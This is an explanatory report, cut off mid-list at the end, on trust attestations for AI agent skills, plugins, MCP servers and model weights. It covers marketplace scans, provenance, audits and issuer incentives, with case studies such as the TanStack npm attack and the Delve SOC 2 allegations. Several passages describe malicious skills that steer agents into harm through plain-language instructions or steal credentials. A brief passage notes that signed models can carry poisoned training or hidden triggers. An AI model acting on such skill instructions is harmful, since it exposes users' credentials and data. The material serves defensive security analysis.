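# Trust attestations for AI tools and what happens when issuers fail

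## What a trust attestation is and who issues them for AI tools

A trust attestation is a statement, made by someone other than the maker, that a tool has some property. The claim can be modest (this file came from that company) or ambitious (this file contains no malware). Every attestation has an issuer, who makes it; a subject, which it describes; and a relying party, the person, company or program that acts on it. A maker's praise for its own product is advertising, and marketplaces try to keep it separate from attestations. For example, ClawHub is the marketplace for add-ons, called skills, to the open-source AI agent OpenClaw. OpenClaw's *Publishing* lists "verified", "certified" and "audited" among the labels that publishers may not attach to their own skills.

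### The tools, and the permissions they receive

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal over many steps, running commands, reading files and calling other services. People extend agents with add-ons, often written by strangers.

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts. According to Agent Skills, the open standard's site, an agent reads only the name and description of each skill at startup. When a task matches a description, the agent reads the full instructions and follows them, running the scripts if needed. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems. An MCP server is a program that uses this standard to offer an agent tools, such as access to a calendar or a database. A plugin bundles several of these parts into one download, often with hooks, which are commands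 that run automatically at set moments. The model is the trained network that drives the agent. Users reach it through a company's service or download it as a file of numerical weights.

Installing one of these add-ons usually grants its author far more than the description suggests. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the user consents only to the actions a skill declares, but installation grants every action the agent can take, including file operations, network calls and starting other programs. The user has to trust the skill's author not to misuse the undeclared actions. The grant also lasts across sessions and applies to the skill's identity instead of a fixed version. If the author, or a thief with the author's password, later edits the skill, the new version keeps the old approval. The paper cites a July 2026 campaign that collected login keys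 and cloud credentials from developers' machines and passed 1.7 million installations before anyone disrupted it.

The agent offers little protection against this because, when a skill's instructions direct it to run a bundled script, the model receives the script's output but not its source code. In August 2026, the software company Red Hat described a similar exposure in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A plugin's scripts run there with the user's full permissions, and whoever operates an MCP server can change what it returns without changing the plugin's code, so reviewing that code would not reveal the change.

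Earlier add-ons carried less risk. The ChatGPT plugins of 2023 and 2024 ran on their providers' servers, could perform only the operations in a declared list, and went through mandatory review. Li and colleagues describe how MCP and then skills removed those limits to make add-ons more flexible and easier to write.

The size of *A* depends on the program that hosts the agent. A skill runs inside a sandbox (an isolated environment) on Anthropic's programming interface, but the same skill can run with the user's own privileges in Claude Code. Claude Code also has an optional sandbox and a manual mode in which it asks before it edits files or runs most commands. These controls limit the damage a bad skill can do, but they don't show whether the skill is bad. An attestation is meant to provide that information, which is hard to do for skills. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah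 and colleagues, 2026) classes a conventional tool as verifiable before use, because it has a formal description to check against, and a skill as only partly verifiable.

### One plugin, from submission to installation

Anthropic's plugin directory illustrates the three roles. A developer submits a plugin from a repository on the code-hosting site GitHub. Anthropic's portal checks through GitHub whether the developer's account can write to that repository, which makes it harder to submit someone else's code. The developer then runs a set of validation checks. The result applies to one commit, or saved state of the code, so the developer has to validate again after any change. The developer also answers questions about whether the plugin reads personal data, where it sends data, how long it keeps it, and whether it is for people under 18.

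After submission, Anthropic checks the newest commit against the directory's rules again and runs a security scan. The version passes, fails, or waits for a human reviewer to clear it. The criteria come from a published policy that requires a tool's description to match what the tool does. It also bans hidden or encoded instructions and add-ons that direct Claude to fetch further instructions from elsewhere. By default, an Anthropic reviewer publishes each passing version, though later versions of some plugins go live automatically once they pass.

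When a user installs a plugin from Anthropic's official marketplace inside Claude Code, a pane first shows the plugin's description and can also list the commands, hooks and servers it will add. The user then picks a scope, either every project on the machine or one project only. Plugins from the official marketplace update automatically unless the user turns this off. Anthropic leaves automatic updates off by default for community and third-party marketplaces.

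In this example, the issuer is Anthropic and the subject is one commit of one plugin. The relying parties are the user and Claude Code, which continues to fetch new versions automatically. The statement amounts to "this version passed our checks", but its strength varies across Anthropic's listings. Anthropic tells users that plugins get a basic automated review and that those with an "Anthropic Verified" badge have had an additional review for quality and safety. It also tells them that there are limits to what it can review. Anthropic makes a narrower claim for MCP servers, which it reviews against its listing criteria but does not audit for security.

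### How certificates, signatures and hashes work

Browsers have relied on attestations about websites since the 1990s, and most newer schemes borrow their parts.

The basic part of a trust attestation is a digital signature. A signer generates two linked numbers, a secret private key *sk* and a public key *pk* that anyone may have. The signer uses *sk* to compute a short value *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*) from a message *m*. Anyone with *pk* can then run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which for practical purposes succeeds only if a holder of *sk* signed exactly that message. A successful check shows that the message has not changed since it was signed, but not that it is true or that the signer was the key's rightful owner.

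A web certificate is a signed message that, as Fernando Gont explains, binds a domain name to a public key. It comes about in a few steps:

1. The operator of example.org generates a key pair and sends the public key to a certificate authority (CA).
2. The CA asks for proof of control over the domain, for instance by having the operator place a value of the CA's choosing at an address on the site.
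3. The CA signs a statement that this public key belongs to example.org until a given date.
4. When a visitor arrives, the site presents the certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key.
5. The browser checks the name, the date and the CA's signature.

To check the CA's signature, the browser needs the CA's public key, which must come from a source it already trusts. Each browser or operating system therefore relies on a root store, a list of the CAs it accepts. Often a listed CA signs a certificate for an intermediate CA, which signs the site's certificate, and the browser follows the chain back to the listed CA. The companies behind the major browsers and operating systems decide which CAs to list, and most people who depend on those decisions have never heard of the list. Claude Code has a rough equivalent. It automatically registers Anthropic's official marketplace when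 a user first starts it in a terminal, and the user or their employer has to add any others.

An ordinary web certificate confirms only that the browser has reached whoever controls a domain such as example.org. A scammer who registers a domain can get one as easily as a bank can. Certificate authorities can check control of a domain automatically, which is a large part of why the system works at the scale of the web. An issuer attesting that a skill is harmless has no comparable test.

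Software attestations also depend on hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fixed-length value, called a hash. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 256 bits, written as 64 characters. Changing one letter of the file produces an entirely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. If the hash of a downloaded file matches the one in an attestation, the file is the one the issuer examined.

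ClawHub's *VirusTotal security* (2026), a results page for version 6.2.0 of one skill, is a short example. It lists the verdict "benign", dated April 30, 2026, at 6:15 a.m., and a hash beginning bb66e691. Anyone with a copy of that release can compute its hash and compare the two, but the hash is useful only if someone makes that comparison. According to OSV's *OpenClaw B-M3*, an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, versions of OpenClaw up to 2026.4.1 could install plugin archives from ClawHub without enforcing such a check. OpenClaw's developers fixed this in version 2026.4.8.

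### The attestations on offer in late 2026

Scan verdicts are the attestations that users of agent marketplaces see most often. OpenClaw keeps each new ClawHub release out of search and download until that exact file passes automated checks, and OpenClaw's *Security Audits* lists several scanners behind the published result. The marketplace skills.sh displays verdicts from an outside firm. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *clawhub* (2026), for example, grades a skill for managing ClawHub packages "Warn", partly because the skill downloads and installs further code. Li and colleagues, and Red Hat, both wrote in 2026 that the marketplaces they studied had no mandatory or central vetting. That is no longer true of ClawHub or Anthropic's directory, which both check a version before it goes live.

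Other attestations cover who published a tool or how it was built, not how it behaves. The maintainers of the official MCP Registry, a public index of MCP servers, verify that a publisher controls the GitHub account or domain in a server's name. The Model Context Protocol project leaves code scanning to package registries and marketplaces. A signed provenance attestation records where and how a file was built. Sigstore, the main open-source tool for signing provenance, issues short-lived certificates tied to an identity and enters each signature in a public log, according to Red Hat.

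Company audits assess individual tools even less directly. In a SOC 2 report, an accountant assesses whether a company has and follows its stated security controls, so a company with a clean report can still ship a dangerous plugin. Certifications for whole agents, such as AIUC-1, are newer. Government institutes and independent laboratories evaluate models.

| Attestation | Issuer | Thing examined | Who pays |
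|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace scan verdict | The marketplace or an outside scanning firm | The files of one release | The marketplace or the scanning firm |
| Verified-publisher badge | The registry or marketplace | Control of an account, domain or name | The registry or marketplace |
| Signed provenance | A build service together with a signing service | The source and build process of one file | Backers of the public signing service, or a company running its own |
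| Company audit (SOC 2, ISO 27001) | An accounting firm or certification body | A company's security controls | The company under audit |
| Agent certification | An auditor working to a published standard | A whole agent and its vendor's controls | The agent's vendor |
| Model evaluation | A government institute or independent laboratory | A model's abilities and behaviour in tests | Taxpayers, donors or the developer |

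The badge names in these rows can be misleading. "Anthropic Verified" sounds like a check on the publisher, but it means the plugin received an extra review. The payer column matters because payment can bias a verdict. Neither Anthropic nor OpenClaw lists a fee among the steps for submitting a tool, which suggests that the stores and their scanning partners pay for the checks. In company audits and agent certifications, the party under examination hires the examiner. Website operators likewise had to pay a certificate authority (CA) for a certificate before the free CA Let's Encrypt existed, according to the paper *Let's Encrypt*.

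### Three ways an issuer fails

An attacker can break into an issuer, the issuer can make a mistake, or its incentives can lead it to approve something it shouldn't. The relying party's software cannot detect these failures, because in all three cases the signature is valid and the hash matches.

An intruder who controls an issuer's keys or systems can produce attestations that the issuer never meant to make. In 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and obtained a false certificate for Google's domains. In a plugin store, an intruder could similarly target the account or system that marks a version as passed.

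A mistaken issuer is honest but reaches the wrong conclusion. When OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, would scan ClawHub's skills, it warned that a skill that uses ordinary language to steer an agent into harm would not trigger a virus signature. It also expected some harmless skills to be flagged. Issuers can also award badges by mistake. HEAL Security reported that some ClawHub plugins carried an official badge they had not earned. The security firm Manifold read through the plugins and found no planted malicious code, but a later update could have introduced some without warning.

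Bad incentives are harder to prove from outside. An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to approve, and so does a store that wants a large catalogue. Concern for reputation discourages bad approvals, but only if outsiders can detect them and trace them to the issuer. Honest mistakes include both wrong approvals and wrong rejections, and better methods reduce them. Financial incentives bias decisions towards the paying party, and a better scanner helps little if the issuer has a reason to ignore its findings.

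The remedy depends on what caused the failure. After a break-in, the issuer has to replace its keys and withdraw anything the intruder could have signed. After a mistake, it corrects the verdict and looks for similar errors. If the issuer's incentives were the cause, having the same issuer re-examine the tool does little good, and someone has to change who pays the issuer or stop accepting its attestations.

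### The life of an attestation

1. The people running the scheme decide what the attestation will claim.
2. They choose an issuer and settle who pays.
3. The issuer examines the tool. Reviewers may read it before listing, scanners may search its files, and testers or auditors may examine a model or a whole agent.
4. The issuer ties the verdict to the exact code that will run, usually with a hash.
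5. The issuer repeats the examination as the tool changes and as new attacks come to light.
6. If a verdict proves wrong, the issuer withdraws it, and the news has to reach machines that already have the tool installed.
7. If the issuer itself fails, relying parties stop accepting its attestations.
8. At every point, each relying party decides how much weight a badge can bear for the use it has in mind.

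## Deciding what an attestation should claim

An attestation is useful only if someone could show it to be false, so narrow claims are better. "This account uploaded this file" has one meaning and one test, whereas "this tool is safe" doesn't specify who will use the tool, with which permissions, or what counts as harm.

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, sorts claims about models into three forms, which also fit other tools. An integrity claim gives an artifact's hash. A provenance claim gives the process and inputs that produced it. A property claim covers anything else, such as a test score. Each form ends with "as attested by identity A", and CoSAI wants relying parties to decide whether they trust A before they check the signature. If they later catch A in a false claim, they can stop accepting A's other claims, but they can only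 catch it if the claim was specific enough to check.

### Six claims, from narrow to broad

| Claim | What would show it false | What readers wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| This party published the tool | Evidence that someone else controlled the account or domain | The publisher is honest |
| This service built the tool from this source | Build records that point to another source or process | The source is harmless and nobody interfered with the build |
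| The content matches the description | A file, permission or connection that the description omits | Whatever the description does mention is harmless |
| This scan found no malware | A scan log with a different result, or for a different file | The file contains no malware |
| The maker follows good practice | Records of skipped reviews or shared passwords | This particular release is sound |
| The tool is safe | Depends on what the issuer meant by "safe" | The tool is safe for any user, with any data |

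The claim that a scan found no malware is easy to misread. It describes the result of a search, so it remains true even if the scanner missed something. "Contains no malware" is a much stronger claim, which a single hidden payload would disprove. ClawHub's one-word verdict, "benign", could be read as either claim.

Checking a skill against its description takes judgement, because the description is ordinary prose. Two honest reviewers may disagree about whether a "writing assistant" should read the user's contacts. A match also doesn't rule out unwanted behaviour, since a tool can send every document to its maker and still match a description that discloses this.

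"Safe" is the hardest claim to test. No examination could establish that a tool will never cause harm, and if "safe" instead means that the issuer considers the risk acceptable, nobody can refute it until the issuer states a threshold.

### Web certificates and phishing sites

Web certificates are the longest-running example of a narrow claim in wide use. An ordinary certificate proves only that its holder controls a domain. The operator of a phishing site usually has that control, so the certificate authority makes no error when it issues the site a certificate.

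In *PhiShark2026*, Çolhak, Demirkıran and colleagues (2026) scanned live phishing pages reported between April and August 2026, along with a random sample of ordinary sites. They obtained certificate data in 95.4% of 33,387 phishing scans and 98.6% of 34,115 ordinary ones. For a visitor choosing between sites like these, learning that a site has a certificate multiplies the odds of phishing by 95.4/98.6, or about 0.97, so it should hardly change the visitor's mind.

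These figures count the certificates that sites presented. Some might have failed a browser's checks, but most probably passed, because Let's Encrypt and Google Trust Services, which the major browsers accept, issued about 91% of the certificates in the phishing scans outside free hosting platforms. eSecurity Planet's *Suspected Phishing Sites Use Valid TLS Certificates to Mimic WhatsApp and Instagram* (August 2026) reported one group of suspected imitations with valid certificates. CircleID (2018) reported a count by the security firm PhishLabs in which the share of phishing sites using HTTPS, the encrypted connection that relies on certificates, rose from 25% in the third quarter of 2017 to 49% a year later.

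Pelekoudas, Bolis and colleagues (2026) reported a much lower figure in *TLS Certificate and Domain Feature Analysis of Phishing Domains*. They found certificates for only 270 of 762 phishing domains under Denmark's .dk, or 35.4%. However, they looked the certificates up in a search engine's database instead of contacting the sites. That database had no certificates for 12% of popular Danish sites and 57% of less popular ones, so gaps in it may explain much of the difference. They also found that no single feature of a certificate or domain reliably identified phishing.

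On whether certificate authorities should claim more, Aas (2015), who headed the organisation behind Let's Encrypt, argued that they make poor watchdogs over content and doubted that issuing certificates was the right point at which to police phishing. Let's Encrypt checked domains against a Google service for a time but later stopped, according to *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware*, a thread on its support forum. The thread recommends reporting bad sites to Google and Microsoft, whose warnings reach users more effectively.

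Even for an extended validation certificate, the stricter kind, the authority verifies only which legal entity controls the site. The *Latest Extended Validation Guidelines* (2026) from the CA/Browser Forum, a body of certificate authorities and browser makers, exclude any assurance that the entity is honest, obeys the law or is "safe" to do business with.

### Genuine provenance on malicious packages

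Provenance is a broader claim than identity, but an attack in May 2026 showed its limits. TanStack is a family of open-source libraries for building web applications, distributed through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. According to OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on May 11, between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC. Installing one ran a program that collected cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and login keys. The program also looked for other packages the victim maintained and republished them with the same malicious code. It spread to more than 170 packages, including some under the names of the AI company Mistral and the automation company UiPath.

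All 84 versions carried genuine provenance, which named TanStack's real repository and its real release process. The attacker had not stolen an npm password or edited the release instructions. TanStack released its packages through GitHub Actions, an automated build service, where each release job receives a short-lived credential that proves its identity to npm and to the signing service. Three weaknesses combined to put that credential in the attacker's hands:

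1. The build service ran an outsider's proposed change with the trust it gave the project's own code, before any maintainer had accepted the change.
2. Build jobs shared a store of reusable files. The outsider's code left tampered files there, and a later release job loaded them.
3. Code running inside the release job could reach the job's credential. The attacker's code took it and used it to publish and sign the packages.

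The signing service received a valid credential from the expected job, so it signed. A relying party that accepted only packages from TanStack's usual builder would have accepted these too.

InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* recounts that outside researchers noticed the attack within about 20 minutes, while TanStack's own alerts missed it. TanStack later acknowledged that discovery could have taken far longer if the malware had not accidentally broken the project's tests. Both release jobs failed but still produced packages, and an alert for that combination could have revealed the problem within minutes.

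Checking a different claim, that each package contained only what its maker had declared, might also have caught the attack. The provenance claim was accurate, but the main malicious file, about 2.3 megabytes of deliberately unreadable code, was missing from each package's declared list of contents.

### Build Level 2 and Build Level 3

Several reports described the TanStack packages as having valid "SLSA Build Level 3" attestations. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for protecting software between its source code and its users. According to SLSA's account of the attack, the signatures were valid, but npm's built-in provenance meets Build Level 2, not Level 3.

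SLSA's *Build* defines the levels. Level 1 requires provenance, a record of how the package was built, but this record is easy to forge. At Level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs the provenance, so recipients who check the signature can detect tampering after the build. Level 2 also stops an impostor who uploads a package under a confusingly similar name from producing provenance that points to the real project's repository. Level 3 adds protection during the build. The service must prevent one build from influencing another and keep the signing secret out of reach of the build steps that the project's developers define.

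The TanStack attack depended on a shared file store and a reachable credential, and Level 3 rules out both. The SLSA project therefore concludes that a Level 3 platform would have prevented this route. The project is defending its own standard, but its conclusion follows from public requirements. The conference slides *From 0 to SLSA Level 3* describe a way to meet those requirements. The platform writes and signs the record itself after the job ends, so a compromised job never holds the signing credential.

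At Level 2, a relying party has to trust each project's developers to have set up their builds securely, whereas at Level 3 it trusts the build platform instead. On GitHub, developers currently reach Level 3 by using a shared release process that they did not write, so the relying party has to trust whoever controls that process.

Neither level covers the source code. SLSA excludes code quality, makers who set out to distribute malware, and the other packages a product depends on, so a criminal could publish malware with valid Level 3 provenance. The levels also exclude TanStack's first weakness, the decision to run outsiders' code with the project's trust. This gap is especially wide for agent skills, which may consist entirely of written instructions. Provenance can show which repository the instructions came from even if no one has read them.

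npm's documentation makes the limit clear. As npm's *Generating provenance statements* puts it, provenance does not guarantee that a package "has no malicious code". On the package's page, however, the same attestation appears as a green check mark, according to npm's *Viewing package provenance*. Even specialists have claimed too much for it. Martin-Jones, in *Introducing npm package SLSA provenance support*, told users in 2023 that they could use it to ensure that malicious parties had not created or tampered with the code they were running. TanStack's users could not have done so.

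### What a signature on a model proves

Developers can sign a model's weights much as they sign other software. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format. The signer lists the hash of every file in the model, including the weights and configuration, and signs the list. Because one signature covers every file, nobody can pass off a mixture of genuine files from different versions as a single release.

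Google (2025) says the aim is to let users verify that an application's model is exactly the one its developers created. CoSAI reports that since March 2025 NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. According to NVIDIA, users who check one of these models see the message "Verification succeeded" if it is authentic and unaltered.

Verifying a model's signature checks its origin and integrity. A model would still pass if its developer had trained it on poisoned data or given it a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour. CoSAI warns that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. The timing of the signature also affects what it proves. If a developer signs only at publication, an insider could have altered the weights after training, and the signature would then protect the altered version. CoSAI recommends attestations both after training and at publication.

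A signature can still support a claim about behaviour if someone has measured that behaviour. A tester could sign a statement that a model with a given hash scored 90% on a named test. The signature ties the score to those weights and that tester, so a seller could not attach it to a different model. It does not guarantee that the test is relevant or the tester honest, but an outsider with the weights and the test can repeat the measurement, which they could not do for a claim like "this model behaves well". People who use a model through a company's service have no weights to check, so they must take the company's word for which model is running.

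### One "safe" label or several narrow ones

Buyers have good reasons to want one answer. Someone deciding whether to install a calendar plugin is unlikely to read six reports first, and few companies can check every attestation for every component they use. SLSA's designers value levels because a number is easy to understand, and they treat each new track, meaning a separate scale for a separate concern, as a last resort.

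SLSA originally had a single scale of four levels. Version 1.0 dropped the requirements for source code and kept a track for builds, and version 1.2 brought source code back as a separate track. Separate tracks are useful because a project can review its code carefully but build it on a weak platform, or the reverse, and one overall level would not show the difference.

A "safe" label is correct only if every claim beneath it is correct. Suppose it rests on five claims, each correct 95% of the time, with independent errors. All five are then correct only 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of the time. If the errors tend to occur together, that figure rises, but never above 95%. When the label turns out to be wrong, nobody can tell from it which claim failed, so nobody knows which other tools to recheck. After the TanStack attack, by contrast, investigators could trace the failure to build isolation because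 the signatures had worked.

The issuer also lacks information needed to judge whether a skill is safe. A skill may be acceptable in a sandbox with no private data but far too risky on a laptop that holds a company's production passwords, and only the relying party knows where it will run.

Narrow labels alone do not prevent misunderstanding. "Build Level 3" has a precise public definition, but reporters still applied it to Level 2 packages. More labels also mean more work for readers, so many will ignore all of them.

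An attestation can give a single answer without claiming that a tool is safe. SLSA has a format called a verification summary attestation, in which a trusted verifier examines several attestations and signs one result. A company's security team could use it to apply a written policy, such as requiring a plugin to have an approved publisher, Level 3 provenance and a clean result from two scanners in the past week. Employees would see only "approved for test machines". The team might still be wrong, but it knows what those machines contain, and others could check its decision against the policy.

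People without a security team depend on the marketplace to set the policy. It can refuse tools that fail and label the rest with the check it performed, such as "passed an automated scan on December 4". This label is almost as short as "safe", and someone can later check whether it was true.

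## Choosing who issues the attestation and who pays

A marketplace that labels a plugin "passed an automated scan" must decide who runs the scan and who pays for it. Plugin makers have an obvious reason to pay, since a good verdict wins them customers. But an issuer that depends on their fees loses income whenever it refuses to approve a plugin, and the people harmed by a wrong approval are not its customers.

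compliancehub.wiki describes this split for SOC 2 reports. A startup buys the report to satisfy a larger company's questionnaire, and the larger company bears the risk if the report is wrong. The startup wants a clean report soon and at a low price. It gains nothing from a more searching audit unless its customer can tell the difference, and a customer who files the report unread cannot.

If relying parties paid instead, this conflict would disappear, but once one company had paid for a review of a plugin, other users could copy the result for free. Credit rating agencies, which judge whether borrowers will repay their debts, ran into this problem. They sold ratings to investors until the early 1970s, then began charging the borrowers. Economists often give the spread of photocopiers as one reason for the change.

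### Shopping for a verdict

A maker who dislikes one issuer's verdict can try another. This practice, known as forum shopping, weakens attestations even when every issuer is honest. Suppose each of five issuers wrongly passes a malicious plugin 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. A maker who tries all five has a 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, chance of at least one pass. Real issuers share some blind spots, so extra attempts would usually help the maker less than this. Still, a relying party who sees only one pass cannot tell that the other four issuers refused.

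A public register would help. The maker would list the plugin there before any examination began, and each issuer would add its verdict, good or bad. Leading medical journals began requiring something similar in 2005, when they made researchers register clinical trials before enrolling patients.

### When reputation restrains an issuer

The usual defence of maker-pays schemes is that an issuer needs a good name to stay in business. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, examined when that defence holds for rating agencies. In simplified form, their model runs as follows:

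1. A seller offers an investment that may be good or bad, and investors cannot tell which.
2. A rating agency names its fee, studies the investment and forms an imperfect private view of it.
3. The agency tells the seller what rating it would give. The seller pays only if it decides to publish that rating, and otherwise the rating stays private.
4. Investors read what the seller publishes. Some take it at face value, while others allow for the agency's incentives.
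5. If a highly rated investment fails and investors conclude that the agency misled them, the agency loses its future business.

A rating agency that cares only about money will give a good rating to an investment it believes is bad whenever its fee *F* is greater than *pL*, where *p* is the chance that investors catch a false rating and *L* is the future profit the agency would then lose.

The same calculation applies to a plugin reviewer. Suppose the reviewer charges $10,000, gets paid only if it approves, and has just examined a plugin it believes is unsafe.

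| Situation | *p* | *L* | *pL* | More profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside researchers often recheck plugins | 10% | $200,000 | $20,000 | Refuse |
| Few people recheck them | 2% | $200,000 | $4,000 | Approve |
| Researchers recheck, but rivals have cut the reviewer's future profits | 10% | $80,000 | $8,000 | Approve |

Reputation restrains the reviewer only in the first case. In the second, the reviewer has just as much reputation to lose but is unlikely to lose it. This case is realistic for agent skills, because a skill can copy passwords without anyone ever noticing.

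In the third case, Bolton and colleagues found that two rating agencies can serve investors worse than one, contrary to the common view that competition improves quality. This is partly because a second agency gives the seller another rating to choose from. They also found that ratings are more inflated when more investors take them at face value, since agencies can then charge more for a good rating. Some reviewers would refuse to approve an unsafe plugin even if they lost money by refusing, but a maker who can choose its reviewer will look for one who would approve it.

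One remedy is to charge the same fee whatever the verdict. Under a 2008 agreement with New York's attorney general, the three largest rating agencies would collect fees for initial reviews of mortgage securities even if the seller then chose another agency. In the model, payment in advance removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings, but sellers can still hide bad ratings unless they must publish every one. A reviewer paid a flat fee might also go easy on a maker to win next year's contract.

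### Delve and the 494 reports

Delve, a startup valued at $300 million, sells software that prepares companies for SOC 2 and similar audits. Its customers supply evidence about their security, and an outside audit firm is supposed to test that evidence and sign the report. Customers pay Delve, which usually introduces them to the auditor.

In March 2026, a group of anonymous Delve customers writing as DeepDelver alleged in *Delve* that the company wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that the auditors signed them without real checks. The group worked from a spreadsheet that Delve had left open to the public, which linked to 575 files, including 494 SOC 2 reports.

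DeepDelver found one distinctive sentence about device security in 493 of the 494 reports, and an ungrammatical sentence about security policies in 492. The best-known figure from this work, that 493 reports were nearly identical, claims more than that. Both sentences come from the part of a SOC 2 report in which the company describes its own security, where a shared template could be innocent.

The auditors' test results are harder to explain. The leak included 259 Type II reports, which cover how controls worked over a period of months. All of them stated that the auditor could not test the response to security incidents because there had been none, and all left out the same word in that statement. They also all recorded no significant staff changes and no departing customers, which might be true of one young company over three months, but hardly of 259. Some drafts contained the auditor's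 verdict before the customer had described its business. One draft named Accorian on the cover but had the licence number of another firm, Accorp, beneath the conclusion.

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies that the company issues reports. It says Delve provides a draft, and licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final version. It adds that customers may bring their own auditor, and that reports built on the same standard will naturally share wording. DeepDelver had compared drafts with published reports from several customers and found that only a digital signature differed. That comparison proves little on its own, because an auditor who agreed with every word of a draft would also leave it unchanged. But Delve's reply does not explain how 259 sets of independent tests produced the same improbable findings.

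DeepDelver's claims about the auditors resemble the model's second and third cases. The group says that over six months, more than 99% of Delve's customers used Accorp or a firm called Gradient. A Gradient director offered the group a SOC 2 report and its international counterpart, an ISO 27001 certificate, for less than $2,000 together. Delve had cut its price for one customer from $15,000 to $6,000, including an ISO 27001 certificate and a 200-hour security test. DeepDelver also alleges that when customers complained about one auditor, Delve moved them to another. Such an auditor has little reputation to protect, because customers choose the platform and hardly notice who signs the report. Accorp has publicly denied any affiliation with Delve.

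Delve denied the allegations on March 20 and offered free re-audits four days later, according to TechInformed. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Kaushik apologised to customers, conceded that Delve had fallen short of its own standard, and announced that it was dropping some audit firms and halting any automation that touched audits. Kaushik also called the allegations a mix of fabrication and selective quotation, and blamed an attacker who had become a customer under false pretences to take the data. Even if true, the claim about the attacker concerns how the reports got out, not who wrote them. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the startup programme Y Combinator, an early backer, then dropped the company.

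The courts have not settled the matter. A lawsuit over a data breach at Mercor, a supplier of AI training data, names Delve as a defendant. In *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, written for a firm that sells whistleblowing software, Tekieli dates a class action against Delve in federal court in Northern California to April 21, 2026. On May 21, in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, Chio (2026) described the allegations as unproven. Tekieli also reports that the accounting profession's peer review body told reviewers to flag identical testing across different clients. Such a check could have exposed the pattern long before a leak did, because it requires someone to read many reports side by side, which no single customer can do.

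### The LiteLLM breaches

The Mercor breach led some people to connect Delve's audits with a real attack. LiteLLM is an open-source program that lets applications reach many companies' AI models through one interface. Its developers had hired Delve twice for security certification, according to the Korean news site DigitalToday, and advertised the results to business customers. On March 24, 2026, days after DeepDelver's report came out, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) reports that the versions stayed up for about 40 minutes. Mercor was among the victims (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

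Nothing published so far shows that a better audit would have stopped the attack. LiteLLM's developers believe it came through Trivy, an outside security scanner used in their release process, according to the notice in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*. A SOC 2 audit does not cover each release or each third-party tool. A thorough auditor may or may not have asked how far the developers trusted such tools in the release process.

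Later events make the audit an even weaker explanation for the March attack, because LiteLLM published another malicious version after changing auditors. The company had left Delve for Vanta, a rival, and its technology chief said that it would pick its own auditor. It also rebuilt its release process with isolated environments and stronger security gates, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). By September it had a new report from an independent auditor, according to LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*. On October 21, the company's release process built, signed and published the malicious version, as LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, traced that attack to a key that the company had exposed by mistake in May and never revoked. Users downloaded the package about 49,000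 times.

A second Delve customer, Context AI, was involved in an attack on the web-hosting company Vercel. TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident* reports that Context AI has also changed auditors. Delve claimed more than 1,700 customers, many of them young technology companies. Two incidents among that many customers mean little without the incident rate at similar companies that used other auditors, which nobody appears to have published.

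### Who asks for a seal

An issuer can certify untrustworthy customers even if it never takes a bribe. TRUSTe, founded in the 1990s, sold privacy seals for websites to display. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2011) compared sites with and without the seal, using ratings from SiteAdvisor, which tested websites for spyware, spam and similar abuses. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy.

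A dubious site gains much more from a seal than a well-known shop that customers already trust, so it is keener to pay. Economists call this adverse selection. Unless the issuer's checks are strict enough to reject dubious sites, the seal becomes a mild warning sign. Edelman did not find the same pattern for a seal from the Better Business Bureau, which looked into applicants more closely.

TRUSTe's seal covered a site's privacy policy and promised nothing about spyware, though few visitors drew the distinction. The comparison shows that worse sites were more likely to have a seal, but it can't show that the seal made any site worse.

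TRUSTe told the public that it re-examined every certified site each year. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, charged that it had skipped this review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe had also continued to certify sites that described it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. It settled for $200,000, less than $200 for each missed review. A penalty of that size, years after the event, adds almost nothing to *pL*.

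Adverse selection arises when makers choose whether to apply. ClawHub scans every release, so a buyer can't infer anything about a publisher's motives from the fact that its release has a verdict. An optional badge with a fee is more prone to adverse selection, so a buyer should ask what share of applicants the issuer rejects.

### The trial in Gujarat

The best evidence that a change of payer can make auditors more honest comes from factories in western India. The state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to undergo a yearly environmental audit, and each plant traditionally chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. They divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other,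 they changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid auditors a fixed fee, set high enough to cover the cost of a real audit.
- Independent engineers made surprise return visits to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
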